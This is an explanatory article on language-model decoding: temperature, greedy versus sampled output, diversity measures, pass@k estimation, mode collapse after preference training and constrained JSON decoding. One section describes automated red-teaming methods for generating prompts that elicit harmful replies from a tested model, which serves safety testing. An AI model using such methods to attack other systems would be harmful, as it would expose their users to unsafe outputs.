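# Deterministic decoding and the loss of output diversity in language models

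## How text is drawn from a language model's probabilities

A large language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every piece of text that might come next. A second, much simpler procedure, called decoding, picks one piece, appends it and feeds the longer text back to the model, repeating until the answer is complete. A developer can have decoding always pick the most probable piece, which makes it deterministic, or draw pieces at random according to their probabilities.

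Deterministic decoding makes answers easier to repeat and compare, so many people who test models prefer it. But it shows only one of the many answers to which the model assigns probability. The others matter to anyone who wants to know what else the model might write, such as a different story, a wrong sum, or a harmful reply that appears once in a hundred tries.

### Tokens, softmax and temperature

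A language model produces text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, on the order of ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026). At every step, the model computes a number called a logit for each token in the vocabulary. Logits can be negative or positive. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from everything that came before it.

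Temperature, written T, enters at the softmax. If z_v is the logit of token v, then

p(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

with the sum running over the vocabulary. Dividing the logits by T has the same effect as raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1, which makes the arithmetic easy to do by hand. Suppose a model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and everything else zero. At T = 0.5 the power is 2. The squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, they sum to 0.46, and division gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The first token used to be six times as probable as the last and is now thirty-six times as probable. At T = 2 the power is one half, and the square roots pull the three closer together.

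Entropy measures, in bits, the uncertainty in the choice of the next token. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over all tokens, where p is each token's probability. Raising 2 to the entropy gives the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same uncertainty.

| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token | Entropy (bits) | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
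| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.86 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.30 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 1.50 | 2.8 |

Division by zero is undefined, so software treats T = 0 as the limit as temperature approaches zero, where all the probability goes to the top token. Above zero, changing the temperature never changes the order of the tokens or reduces any token's probability to zero.

Aboulalaâ separates reshaping the probabilities from drawing a token from them, two operations that many descriptions treat as one. To draw from three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the computer divides the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces of those lengths, generates a random number, and takes the token whose piece contains it. A single starting number, the seed, completely determines the sequence of random numbers, so sampling again with the same seed and the same probabilities produces the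 same answer.

### The decoding rules

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step instead of drawing one at random. This is what "temperature 0" normally means. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey by Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), points out that this method can miss the model's most probable answer. In a two-token answer, for example, the first token might be A, with probability 0.5, or B, with probability 0.4. The best continuation has probability 0.4 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and ends with an answer of probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. It misses the answer that begins with B, which has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, because it chooses the first token without considering what can follow.

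Beam search is a partial remedy. It keeps the K most probable partial answers, extends each by every possible token, and again keeps the K most probable. With K = 2, it would keep both A and B and find the answer with probability 0.36. Beam search is also deterministic, and it works well when the input largely determines the output, as in translation.

A perfect search, which always finds the single most probable answer, often gives worse results than an inexact one. Welleck and colleagues recount that exact search in machine translation often returned an empty text. This is partly because the most probable sequence can be quite unlike the sequences a model usually produces. Their survey illustrates this with a coin that lands heads with probability 0.51. The most probable result of 100 flips is 100 heads, but that practically never occurs, and a typical run is a near-even mix. Language behaves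 similarly over many steps. If the top token has probability 0.6 at each of ten steps, the whole greedy path has probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006, so only about one sampled answer in 165 would follow it.

Greedy decoding has a further habit of falling into loops. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found with GPT-2, a model of that year, that each repetition of a phrase raised the probability of the next repetition. A rule that always takes the top token has no way out of such a loop. (Current models are far better, and how much of this survives in them is an empirical matter.)

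Plain sampling, also called ancestral sampling, draws each token from the unmodified probabilities (T = 1). It is the only rule here whose answers follow the model's distribution exactly. In the two-step example, it would produce B followed by its best continuation 36% of the time and the greedy answer 20% of the time. Its weakness is the long tail of the vocabulary, where tens of thousands of tokens each have a tiny probability but can together have a noticeable one. If that combined probability is 3% per step, as Aboulalaâ supposes, the chance of drawing at least one implausible token over 500 tokens is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰⁰, which is almost 1. Every later token is then conditioned on the implausible one.

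Two common rules remove the least probable tokens before one is drawn. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. With k = 2, the example of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 becomes 0.67 and 0.33, and the entropy falls from 1.30 to 0.92 bits. Holtzman and colleagues argued that no single k suits every step, because a small k discards good tokens when dozens of continuations are reasonable, and a large k lets in nonsense when only one or two are. They proposed nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.75, it keeps two tokens in the example, but would keep only one if the probabilities were 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01.

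Developers often combine temperature with a cut-off, and the order in which they apply them changes the result. If they apply T = 0.5 first and top-p with p = 0.75 second, the leading token in the example, now at 0.78, meets the threshold by itself, so the step is greedy even though the temperature is not 0. If they apply top-p first, two tokens remain, and the temperature then changes their probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2. Readers therefore cannot tell from "sampled at temperature 0.5" alone how much variety the decoding rule allowed.

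### Measuring how much answers differ

Entropy at a single step is a poor guide to the diversity of finished answers. If two synonyms each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is one bit, but choosing one over the other doesn't change the meaning. Researchers therefore collect several answers to the same prompt and compare the texts. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes measures of form, such as vocabulary and sentence patterns, from measures of content. "Output diversity" can refer to form or content, and results for one do not carry over to the other.

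The simplest measure of form counts distinct word sequences. Distinct-n, as *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) defines it, pools the answers and divides the number of different n-word sequences by the total number. The answers "The answer is yes" and "The answer is no" contain six two-word sequences, four of them different, so they score 0.67. "The answer is yes" and "Indeed, that holds" contain five, all different, so they get the maximum score of 1. The pair that agrees in meaning is therefore rated more diverse than the pair that contradicts itself. Length also distorts the score, since long answers repeat common phrases, so *Beyond Surface Alignment* also uses a version that corrects for length.

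Overlap measures compare the answers with one another. The Jaccard distance, used in *The Geometry of Creative Variability* (2025), is the fraction of the distinct words in two answers that appear in only one of them. Self-BLEU uses a machine translation metric to count the word sequences each answer shares with the others, so a low score means high diversity. These measures fail on the toy answers in the same way. The contradictory pair shares three of its five distinct words, for a distance of 0.4, while the agreeing pair shares none, for a distance of 1.

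Embedding distance is meant to measure how much answers differ in content. A separate model turns each answer into a vector, ideally one close to the vectors of texts with similar meaning. The distance between two answers is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and the diversity of a set is the average distance over all pairs. Embedding-based measures can rank sets differently from counts of distinct word sequences. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), three embedding-based measures ranked sets of answers almost identically, but a count of distinct three-word sequences did not necessarily give the same ranking.

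Diversity measures based on form can miss differences in content. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) used about 3,000 sets of answers in which the researchers had evened out differences of form, so that only content varied. Measures based on word sequences had close to zero correlation with content diversity. This result is partly built in, because the researchers balanced the sets on a distinct-n score, but it does show that such measures can't detect differences in content when the wording gives no clue to them. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) found that the accuracy of form-based measures could also drop below 40% on sets of poor sentences. Garbled text is full of unusual word sequences, so measures that count those sequences give it a high diversity score.

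Embedding distance also has flaws as a measure of diversity, at least in mathematics. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared embedding distance and a distance based on two-word sequences with human judgments of whether two correct solutions to a school-competition problem used the same approach, using 80 pairs of solutions. Both measures missed real differences in method because correct solutions to a problem share much of their wording (a median of 61% of single words in this set). Both also overreacted to light rewording, such as writing a line's equation in another form, which was enough to place two solutions with the same approach further apart than two with different approaches. The measures could still distinguish a set with one approach from a set with two, but they were much worse at distinguishing two approaches from three, which is the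 harder and more useful task.

The remaining option is to count meanings directly. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) treat two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new character names doesn't count as different. They trained a classifier on 1,000 hand-labelled pairs and used it to sort k sampled answers into groups of equivalent answers. The score, distinct_k, is the number of groups. Lee and colleagues use a similar method, but a large language model sorts the answers. It agreed with the human labels on 85% of pairs, about as often as two annotators agreed with each other.

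This measure comes closest to what people usually want to know, but it relies on a classifier that makes mistakes. The *NoveltyBench* classifier matched human labels on 79% of 100 held-out pairs. The definition of "different" also has to suit the purpose. A reader of stories would consider two versions of the same plot duplicates, while a safety tester may need to count a small change of wording as different because it can turn a refusal into a leak. A count over ten answers will also almost always miss a meaning that occurs once in a thousand.

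### The chance of seeing something at least once

That last gap calls for probability rather than a diversity score. Let q be the one-sample rate: the probability that a single sampled answer has some property, such as being correct or being harmful. One answer lacks the property with probability 1 − q. If the k answers are independent, all of them lack it with probability (1 − q)^k, so the at-least-once rate is

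1 − (1 − q)^k

Under this formula, even a small chance of passing grows quickly with more samples. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, shows three problems on which a single sample passed the tests with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With ten samples, the chance of at least one pass is 0.84 for the second problem and 0.05 for the third. With a hundred samples, the third problem's chance rises to 0.39.

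In practice nobody knows q. A tester draws n answers, counts c hits, and wants the at-least-once rate for some k no larger than n. The obvious move is to put c/n into the formula in place of q. Chen and colleagues show that this gives too low a figure on average, and use a different estimator, which the literature calls pass@k:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of groups of k answers that contain no hit. Each group of k independent answers has no hit with probability (1 − q)^k, so the expected share is also (1 − q)^k, and the estimator is unbiased.

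For example, let n = 200, c = 2 and k = 64. A group of 64 has no hit if both hits are among the 136 answers left out, which happens with probability (136/200) × (135/199) = 0.46. The estimate is therefore 1 − 0.46 = 0.54. Putting 2/200 into the simple formula gives 0.47.

An unbiased estimator is right on average, but a single run can be far off. If each answer has a 1% chance of showing a behaviour, the chance that at least one of 64 answers shows it is 0.47. Over many repetitions of the 200-answer test, the unbiased estimator averages 0.47 and the simple formula about 0.42. But in 13% of those repetitions, no answer shows the behaviour and both methods return zero. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends an n of at least two to four times k for a stable figure, and 200 answers for k = 64 meets that. This advice makes sense for a benchmark, where errors average out over many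 problems, but it is too optimistic for a rare behaviour on one prompt, and the estimate should be reported with its uncertainty. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives the estimator's exact distribution for a finite number of runs.

The estimator also needs independent draws for the same prompt, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses. Greedy decoding does not provide them. If the system repeats itself exactly, 200 greedy answers are one answer copied 200 times, so c is either 0 or 200 and the at-least-once rate equals the one-sample rate for every k. A behaviour with a 1% chance under sampling will usually register as 0% under greedy decoding, however many times the prompt is run.

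q therefore depends partly on the decoding rule. Changing the temperature changes q, sometimes in a way that helps at one k and hurts at another. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 when they allowed one answer per problem and 0.8 when they allowed a hundred. A low temperature favours the model's best guess, but with a hundred tries a varied set of answers is more useful because only one has to work.

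### Three things people mean by "reproducible"

A tester and a developer may both ask for reproducible results but want different things. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that argues against deterministic output as a general goal, offers a useful way to distinguish these aims. Readers can accept the distinction without accepting the rest of the paper's argument.

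Bitwise reproducibility, the strictest kind, means that the same request always returns exactly the same text. Programmers need it to track down faults or to check that an update changed nothing.

Distributional reproducibility requires only that outcomes occur at the same rates across repeated runs, so individual answers may differ. If a model complies with a harmful request 1% of the time this week and 1% of the time next week, its behaviour is reproducible in this sense, even if one tester gets no compliant answers in 200 and another gets four. Confirming this takes many samples because two small runs can differ by chance.

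Stability of meaning is a looser requirement than bitwise reproducibility. The wording may vary from run to run, or the prompt may change slightly, as long as the substance of the answer stays the same. For example, a multiple-choice grader meets this requirement if it always picks option B, even if its explanation differs each time. Bitwise reproducibility does not guarantee stable meaning, because a system can always give the same answer to a question but contradict that answer when a comma in the question is moved.

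Greedy decoding does not make output reproducible by itself. Reproducibility also depends on the model version, the software, the hardware and the other requests the server is processing. A tiny rounding difference between runs can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens, and the greedy answer then continues differently. Conversely, a system that computes the same probabilities every time can reproduce a sampled answer exactly from its random seed. A tester on such a system could sample 200 varied answers, record their seeds, and reproduce any of them later.

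## Asking for many different answers, including red-team test prompts

Someone who wants twenty story ideas, or two hundred prompts for testing another model, needs the results to differ. Greedy decoding gives one result per prompt. How much variety this loses depends on how varied the sampled answers would have been. Researchers first studied repetitive loops within a single text and have since moved to similarity across many texts.

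### Loops in GPT-2

Holtzman and colleagues gave a 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2 the openings of web pages, each up to 40 tokens long, and had it continue them for at most 200 tokens. They compared 5,000 continuations per decoding rule with human text and counted a text as repetitive if it ended in three or more repeats of a phrase.

| Decoding rule | Repetitive texts | Self-BLEU | Perplexity |
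|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.66% | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Beam search, K = 16 | 28.94% | 0.44 | 1.48 |
| Top-k with k = 40, T = 0.7 | 8.86% | 0.44 | 3.48 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 0.32 | 13.13 |
| Plain sampling | 0.22% | 0.28 | 22.73 |
| Human text | 0.28% | 0.31 | 12.38 |

Nearly three-quarters of the greedy texts ended in a repeating loop, compared with about one in 350 human texts. Greedy decoding also has the highest Self-BLEU in the table, which means its texts overlap the most with one another. Since the texts continue different openings, the model was reusing the same phrases on different subjects.

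Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives each token in a text. The greedy output's perplexity of 1.50 corresponds to a probability of about two-thirds per token, and the human text's 12.38 to about 8%. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that human text is less predictable because people avoid stating the obvious, and so would not write a text in which every word is the expected one.

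Each copy of a phrase in a loop makes the next copy more probable. Holtzman and colleagues found this effect for the vast majority of phrases they tried, whatever their length, including phrases chosen at random. If each next token in the loop has a probability of 0.9, greedy decoding will always pick it, while sampling will leave the loop after ten tokens on average. If repetition has raised the probability to 0.99, sampling will take a hundred tokens on average to leave.

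*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) points out that top-k and nucleus sampling greatly reduce repetition, even though the continuations the model scores highest still contain it. Sampling at a low temperature brings some of the repetition back, as the 8.86% in the table shows. Plain sampling hardly ever produces loops, but its texts have nearly twice the perplexity of human text and often make no sense.

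### How alike the sampled answers of chat models are

A chat model can write a good story but produce nearly the same one each time. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* treats looping and this gradual loss of variety as one phenomenon, in which the model's internal state stays within a small region as it writes. But the two need different measurements, and measuring the loss of variety requires sampling the same prompt many times.

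In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang and colleagues gave 20 models 1,100 prompts and sampled ten answers to each at temperature 1. They wrote 100 of the prompts themselves, such as "Tell me a riddle", and took the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. The distinct_k score counts groups of equivalent answers. The usefulness score in the table rates each answer's quality on a scale up to 10, gives repeats zero, and gives later answers less weight.

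| Model | Different answers in ten samples | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

On a system that repeats itself exactly, greedy decoding would score 1 for every model. So for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, nine more samples added less than one new answer on average. For the smallest Llama model they added almost six, though many were poor, as its low usefulness score shows. The variety lost to greedy decoding therefore depends as much on the model as on the decoding rule. Within a family, the larger models' answers usually varied less, so a tester who moves from a small model to a large one can't assume that the same number of samples will produce as much variety.

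Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 prompts they had written. As a group, they gave more varied answers than most of the models, even though they all worked or studied at one institution. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars, while all five GPT-4o answers printed in the paper recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. When asked to roll an imaginary 20-sided die, GPT-4o gave 14, 17, 15, 17 and 13. The die rolls are a clear failure, but the car answers are more debatable, because one person asked five times would also name the same car each time, and a user may well want a consistent recommendation.

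Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with embeddings in *Artificial Hivemind*. They sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended user requests, using T = 1 and top-p = 0.9, and reported 25 models in detail. For each model and request, they averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of answers. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, while randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

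They then tried a more permissive setting, with a temperature of 2 and min-p, which drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction (here a tenth) of the top token's. The similarity still exceeded 0.8 for 61.2% of pairs. Changing models didn't help much either. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, and two versions of the Qwen model once produced word-for-word the same motto for a social media page.

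These similarity figures overstate how much the answers converge. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that two answers to the same request share a topic, length and tone, so even if their ideas differ, they will be far more alike than answers to different requests. For a fairer baseline, they measured the similarity between pairs of the 2025 study's own answers that met the same request with different ideas. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. The 2025 study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but a similarity of 0.8 alone doesn't show that two answers contain the same idea.

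Counting ideas directly gives firmer evidence. In the best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind*, models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their answers seemed to fall into two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues gave the request to 15 newer models, 50 times each, and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and a weaver in 13.6%, while dozens of other comparisons appeared occasionally. In the answers they obtained from the 2025 study, a river appeared in 90.2%. They therefore dispute that the answers form two groups, but not that the answers are concentrated on very few ideas. Much of the remaining variety came from five models that tended to offer several metaphors in one reply. Among the 617 answers that committed to one metaphor, the variety was equivalent to only 1.86 equally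 common comparisons.

We don't know whether people would give more varied answers to this prompt. They might also choose the river, which is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers through a crowdsourcing site but discarded them because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

A word test in *CreativityNeuro* (2026) asked models to avoid obvious choices by listing words as unrelated to one another as possible. Across six models and temperatures of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2, each model's ten most frequent words made up an average of 25.5% of its output. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most frequent words in all three model families.

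### Why preference training narrows the answers

A chat model starts as a base model, which developers have trained only to predict text. They then train it on example conversations, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, and after that on human judgments of which answers are better. In the standard method for this last stage, a reward model learns to predict the judgments, and the chat model is trained to get high rewards while staying close to the model it was before this stage. This training often leads to mode collapse, in which the model gives almost all the probability to one or a few answers, even when many would be equally good.

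Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of this to the people who give the judgments. People tend to like familiar text, so between two equally good answers they lean towards the more typical one. The paper writes the reward for an answer y as its true quality, r(y), plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model, p_base(y). The number α measures the raters' taste for typical text, and β measures how strongly training penalises movement away from the base model. The best possible result of training is then

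p(y) ∝ p_base(y)^γ × exp(r(y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The second factor is the same for all equally good answers, so only the first affects their relative probabilities. Raising probabilities to a power above 1 is equivalent to using a temperature below 1. In effect, training builds a low temperature into the model, and decoding applies its own temperature on top.

Suppose a base model can tell three equally good jokes, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and γ is 7 (an illustrative value). After training, the first joke has a probability of 0.992 and the second 0.008. Training raises the chance that ten samples are all the first joke from 0.6% to 92%, so a user who switches to greedy decoding will hardly notice a difference. Raising the temperature to 1.4 lowers the first joke's probability only to 0.970, and the chance that all ten samples are the same is still about 73%.

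A temperature of 7 would restore the original probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but it would also make bad answers more likely. When applied to whole answers, a temperature of γ changes the quality term from r(y) / β to r(y) / (α + β), so differences in quality count for less. Real decoding is even cruder because it applies the temperature to every token, including those where only one choice makes sense.

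In *Control the Temperature* (2025), Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues show how a single such token can ruin an answer. In one school arithmetic problem, Llama 3.1 8B's greedy choice for the price of a pair of football boots was 20, which led to the correct total of 115. Continuing from 30 instead led to 105. The researchers trained a small classifier to recognise positions where a random draw is likely to spoil the result, and used greedy decoding there and sampling elsewhere. At higher temperatures, this gave a better balance of accuracy and diversity than min-p alone. The diversity was in word sequences, so some of it may only be different phrasing of the same solution.

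The evidence that raters favour typical text comes from HelpSteer, a public set of rated answers. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that raters had marked as equally correct, and checked whether the answer that a base model found more probable also got a higher score for helpfulness. It did, with α estimated at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. This supports the hypothesis, but two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity. If clear writing is also more probable, some of the measured "typicality bias" is a reasonable preference for better answers.

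The theory also doesn't account for part of the loss. The same researchers measured the diversity of poems from Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model whose developers published a version from each stage of training. The diversity score, based on embedding distance, fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training. In percentage points, more than half the loss came before preference training, though base models also wander off the task, which raises an embedding-based score. By contrast, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. After training, between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, produced answers that all had the same meaning.

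Researchers haven't settled which stage reduces diversity most, and the answer may differ between models. The training texts can also reduce it. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how researchers traced one open model's tendency to write about a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its later training data. Chat templates, the fixed markers around each turn of a conversation, may narrow the output as well. None of these causes lies in the decoding rule, so changing the rule does little to counter them.

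*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, which examined book reviews and computer programs, found that narrower output is sometimes better, since models more often write efficient code. This helps someone who wants one working program but hurts someone who wants a range of opinions about a book.

### Getting variety through the prompt

A collapsed model can still give other answers when the prompt requires them. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang and colleagues compared several ways to ask for varied answers, using three models and eight answers per prompt. Rewording the request each time helped only slightly, as did a standing instruction to give every user a novel answer. When the earlier answers were kept in the conversation and the model was asked for a different one, all three models roughly matched the variety of the eight human writers.

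Asking for several answers at once works in a similar way, since the first joke is already in the context when the model writes the second. Verbalized sampling also asks for probabilities, so a prompt might request five jokes and the probability of each. The paper *Verbalized Sampling* argues that a collapsed model gives the most typical joke when asked for one, but gives something like the distribution it learned from its original training text when asked for a distribution. On creative writing, diversity was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with a direct request. After preference training, Tulu 3 kept about two-thirds of the base model's diversity with this method and less than a quarter with a direct request. In tests on two other models, the benefit held across temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4.

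The benefit of asking for probabilities is less clear. People rated pairs of outputs for dissimilarity on a scale from 1 to 4. For jokes, the direct request scored 1.83, a plain list 2.93, and verbalized sampling, which adds probabilities to the list, 3.01, so the list accounted for nearly all the gain. For poems, the scores were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39, and the probabilities seem to have helped more. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested the idea on simple questions with many correct answers. With GPT-4o and up to 100 answers, a plain request for all the answers covered 92.8% of the correct ones, and also asking for probabilities covered 87.2%. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. These results suggest starting with the plain list.

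Lists and follow-up requests also work with greedy decoding. A single greedy output can list twenty ideas, and the list will be the same each time as long as the system computes the same probabilities. The answers are not independent draws, however, so the at-least-once formula doesn't apply to them. One harmful idea in a list of twenty is weak evidence of how often a user who asks for a single idea would receive a harmful one.

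Another approach is to put the variation into the instructions. Wong, Orlovskiy and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleStrat*, start from the observation that GPT-4 puts 87% of its probability on California when asked to name a US state. Their method has three steps:

1. The model proposes ways to divide the possible answers roughly in half, such as east or west of the Mississippi.
2. It estimates what share of the answers lies on each side.
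3. A program picks one side of each division at random, in proportion to those shares, and adds the choice to the prompt, which might now ask for a southern state east of the Mississippi.

The probability of an answer s is then a sum over all the prompts the program might pick:

P(s) = Σ P(prompt) × P(s given prompt)

With greedy decoding on a system that always gives the same output for the same prompt, the last factor is 1 for one answer and 0 for all others, so there can't be more different answers than prompts. Two divisions give four prompts and at most four states. To get all fifty states, the user needs at least six divisions, since five give only 32 prompts.

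The benefit has been uneven. On 105 questions with an average of 28.7 correct answers each, *SimpleStrat* raised the share of correct answers that GPT-4o found in 100 tries by 0.05. The slides for *SimpleStrat* report up to five times the coverage. They also report that, with varied prompts, story outlines written at temperature 0 were about as far apart in embedding distance as those written at temperature 1, so greedy decoding reduced this measure of variety only slightly.

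The text that varies between prompts can be meaningless. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) lists a method called String Seed of Thought, which uses random strings as a source of randomness. If users put a random string into the prompt themselves and record it, they can send the same prompt again.

### Writing test prompts for red-teaming

Red-teamers often use one model to write prompts for testing another. With a fixed instruction and greedy decoding, the first model writes the same prompt every time, so red-teamers need a source of variety. They also need prompts that make the tested model misbehave, and these two aims conflict.

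*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez and colleagues, 2022) describes four ways to generate tests and shows where eliciting harmful replies conflicts with keeping the tests diverse. In the first and simplest, the researchers sampled many tests from a pretrained model with one fixed prompt. Most of these tests can fail, because a few successes among thousands or millions are enough to reveal a problem. In the second, they added earlier successful tests to the prompt as examples, choosing a new random subset each time so that the model wouldn't keep imitating the same few. In the third, they trained the test-writing model on successful tests, but went through the data only once, partly to preserve diversity. In the fourth, they used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to maximise the average harmfulness of the replies.

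That last objective alone does not reward variety. If one test earns an average reward of 0.9 and another 0.8, a writer that produces both equally often earns 0.85, while one that produces only the first earns 0.9. Training therefore pushes all the probability towards the single best test, which is mode collapse again, and sampling from the trained writer then gives little more variety than greedy decoding. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) builds on the work of Perez and colleagues and adds exploration strategies from reinforcement learning to make the tests more diverse.

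*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel and colleagues, 2024) splits red teaming into two stages. The first generates a varied set of goals, each with an instruction for the writing model and criteria for judging whether a test achieves it. The second draws goals from this set and trains the writing model to achieve them. Because the reward depends on the goal, a test that works well for one goal earns little when the instruction asked for another. Most of the variety comes from the first stage, so it doesn't have to survive the second stage's training for success. If the first stage generates a narrow set of goals, the tests will still be narrow, however well the second stage works.

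The share of tests that succeed, which is the usual summary figure, can hide this conflict. Suppose one writer produces 1,000 tests of which 500 succeed, all by exposing the same weakness. Another produces 1,000 of which 50 succeed, and these expose 20 weaknesses. The first has ten times the success rate, but the developer learns much more from the second. Reporting diversity separately doesn't fix the problem, because tests can be varied even if none of them succeed. It is better to count the different weaknesses that the successful tests expose, much as Troshin and colleagues measured diversity only over correct solutions. This count needs a definition of "different" that suits the developer, such as one weakness for each fix required.

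### Random draws or varied instructions

A tester can get varied prompts by sampling repeatedly from one instruction or by writing many instructions. Repeated sampling is simple but leaves coverage to chance. If the model writing the prompts chose evenly among 20 topics, it would need about 72 draws on average to cover them all. Collapsed models choose much less evenly. If a topic comes up in only 1% of draws, the tester needs 299 draws for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

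Varied instructions guarantee that the tester at least requests a test on each topic. A list of 12 topics, 5 kinds of user and 4 scenarios yields 240 combinations, and with greedy decoding each gives one test. Because the log records which combination produced each test, the tester can see whether failures cluster around one topic or kind of user. An instruction to test medical questions from a worried parent also keeps its meaning when a new model writes the tests, whereas a saved seed will produce unrelated text.

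The 240 instructions may still produce far fewer than 240 different tests. Small changes of wording are the weakest kind of variation. Paraphrasing did poorly in *NoveltyBench*, and Schaeffer and colleagues tried five reworded requests for metaphors. The strongest version, which cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery, more than tripled one embedding-based measure of diversity. But the number of different ideas rose only from the equivalent of 3.34 equally common ideas to 3.99, a change that could easily be chance. It is safer to change what the test is about and then count how many different tests result.

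A list also contains only what its author thought of. Random draws can produce a topic nobody listed, and they are the only way to learn how often the writer would produce a given test by itself. The share of the 240 combinations that yield a successful test doesn't measure this, because it depends on how the tester composed the list. For discovery, it makes sense to combine the two methods by drawing several samples from each instruction.

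This doesn't have to cost any reproducibility. A test prompt is a piece of text, and once a tester has saved it, anyone can send it again, whether it came from a greedy writer or a random one. Greedy decoding in the writing model matters only to someone who needs to regenerate the tests from their instructions, for example to check that the saved set is what the procedure really produces. (How many times to sample the model under test is a separate decision.)

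## Forcing answers into a fixed format

Software that reads a model's answers usually needs them in an exact format. This is often JSON, a text format that stores values in named fields, as in {"verdict": "safe", "score": 3}. A single missing quotation mark can make an answer unreadable to the program. Developers can ask for JSON in the prompt, but models don't always produce it correctly, so many developers also use constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the format.

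### Blocking invalid tokens

The developer describes the format in a grammar, a set of formal rules that separates valid texts from invalid ones. Decoding then repeats four steps:

1. A parser, which is a program that checks text against the grammar, reads what the model has written so far and works out which tokens can still lead to a valid text.
2. The decoder sets the probability of every other token to zero, which researchers call masking.
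3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. A decoding rule picks one of the remaining tokens.

Suppose the verdict field accepts only "safe" and "unsafe", and the model gives "safe" a probability of 0.5, "unsafe" 0.2 and "unclear" 0.3. The mask removes "unclear" and rescales the other two probabilities to about 0.71 and 0.29. Greedy decoding then writes "safe" every time, while sampling writes "unsafe" about 29% of the time. Neither method's output shows that the model gave "unclear" a probability of 0.3.

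The fourth step can use any decoding rule. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) lists greedy decoding, beam search and top-k sampling as compatible with a mask. Constrained output can therefore still vary, and a tester who needs both valid JSON and a range of answers can sample under the mask. The format limits that range, from two values in the verdict field to almost anything in a free-text field.

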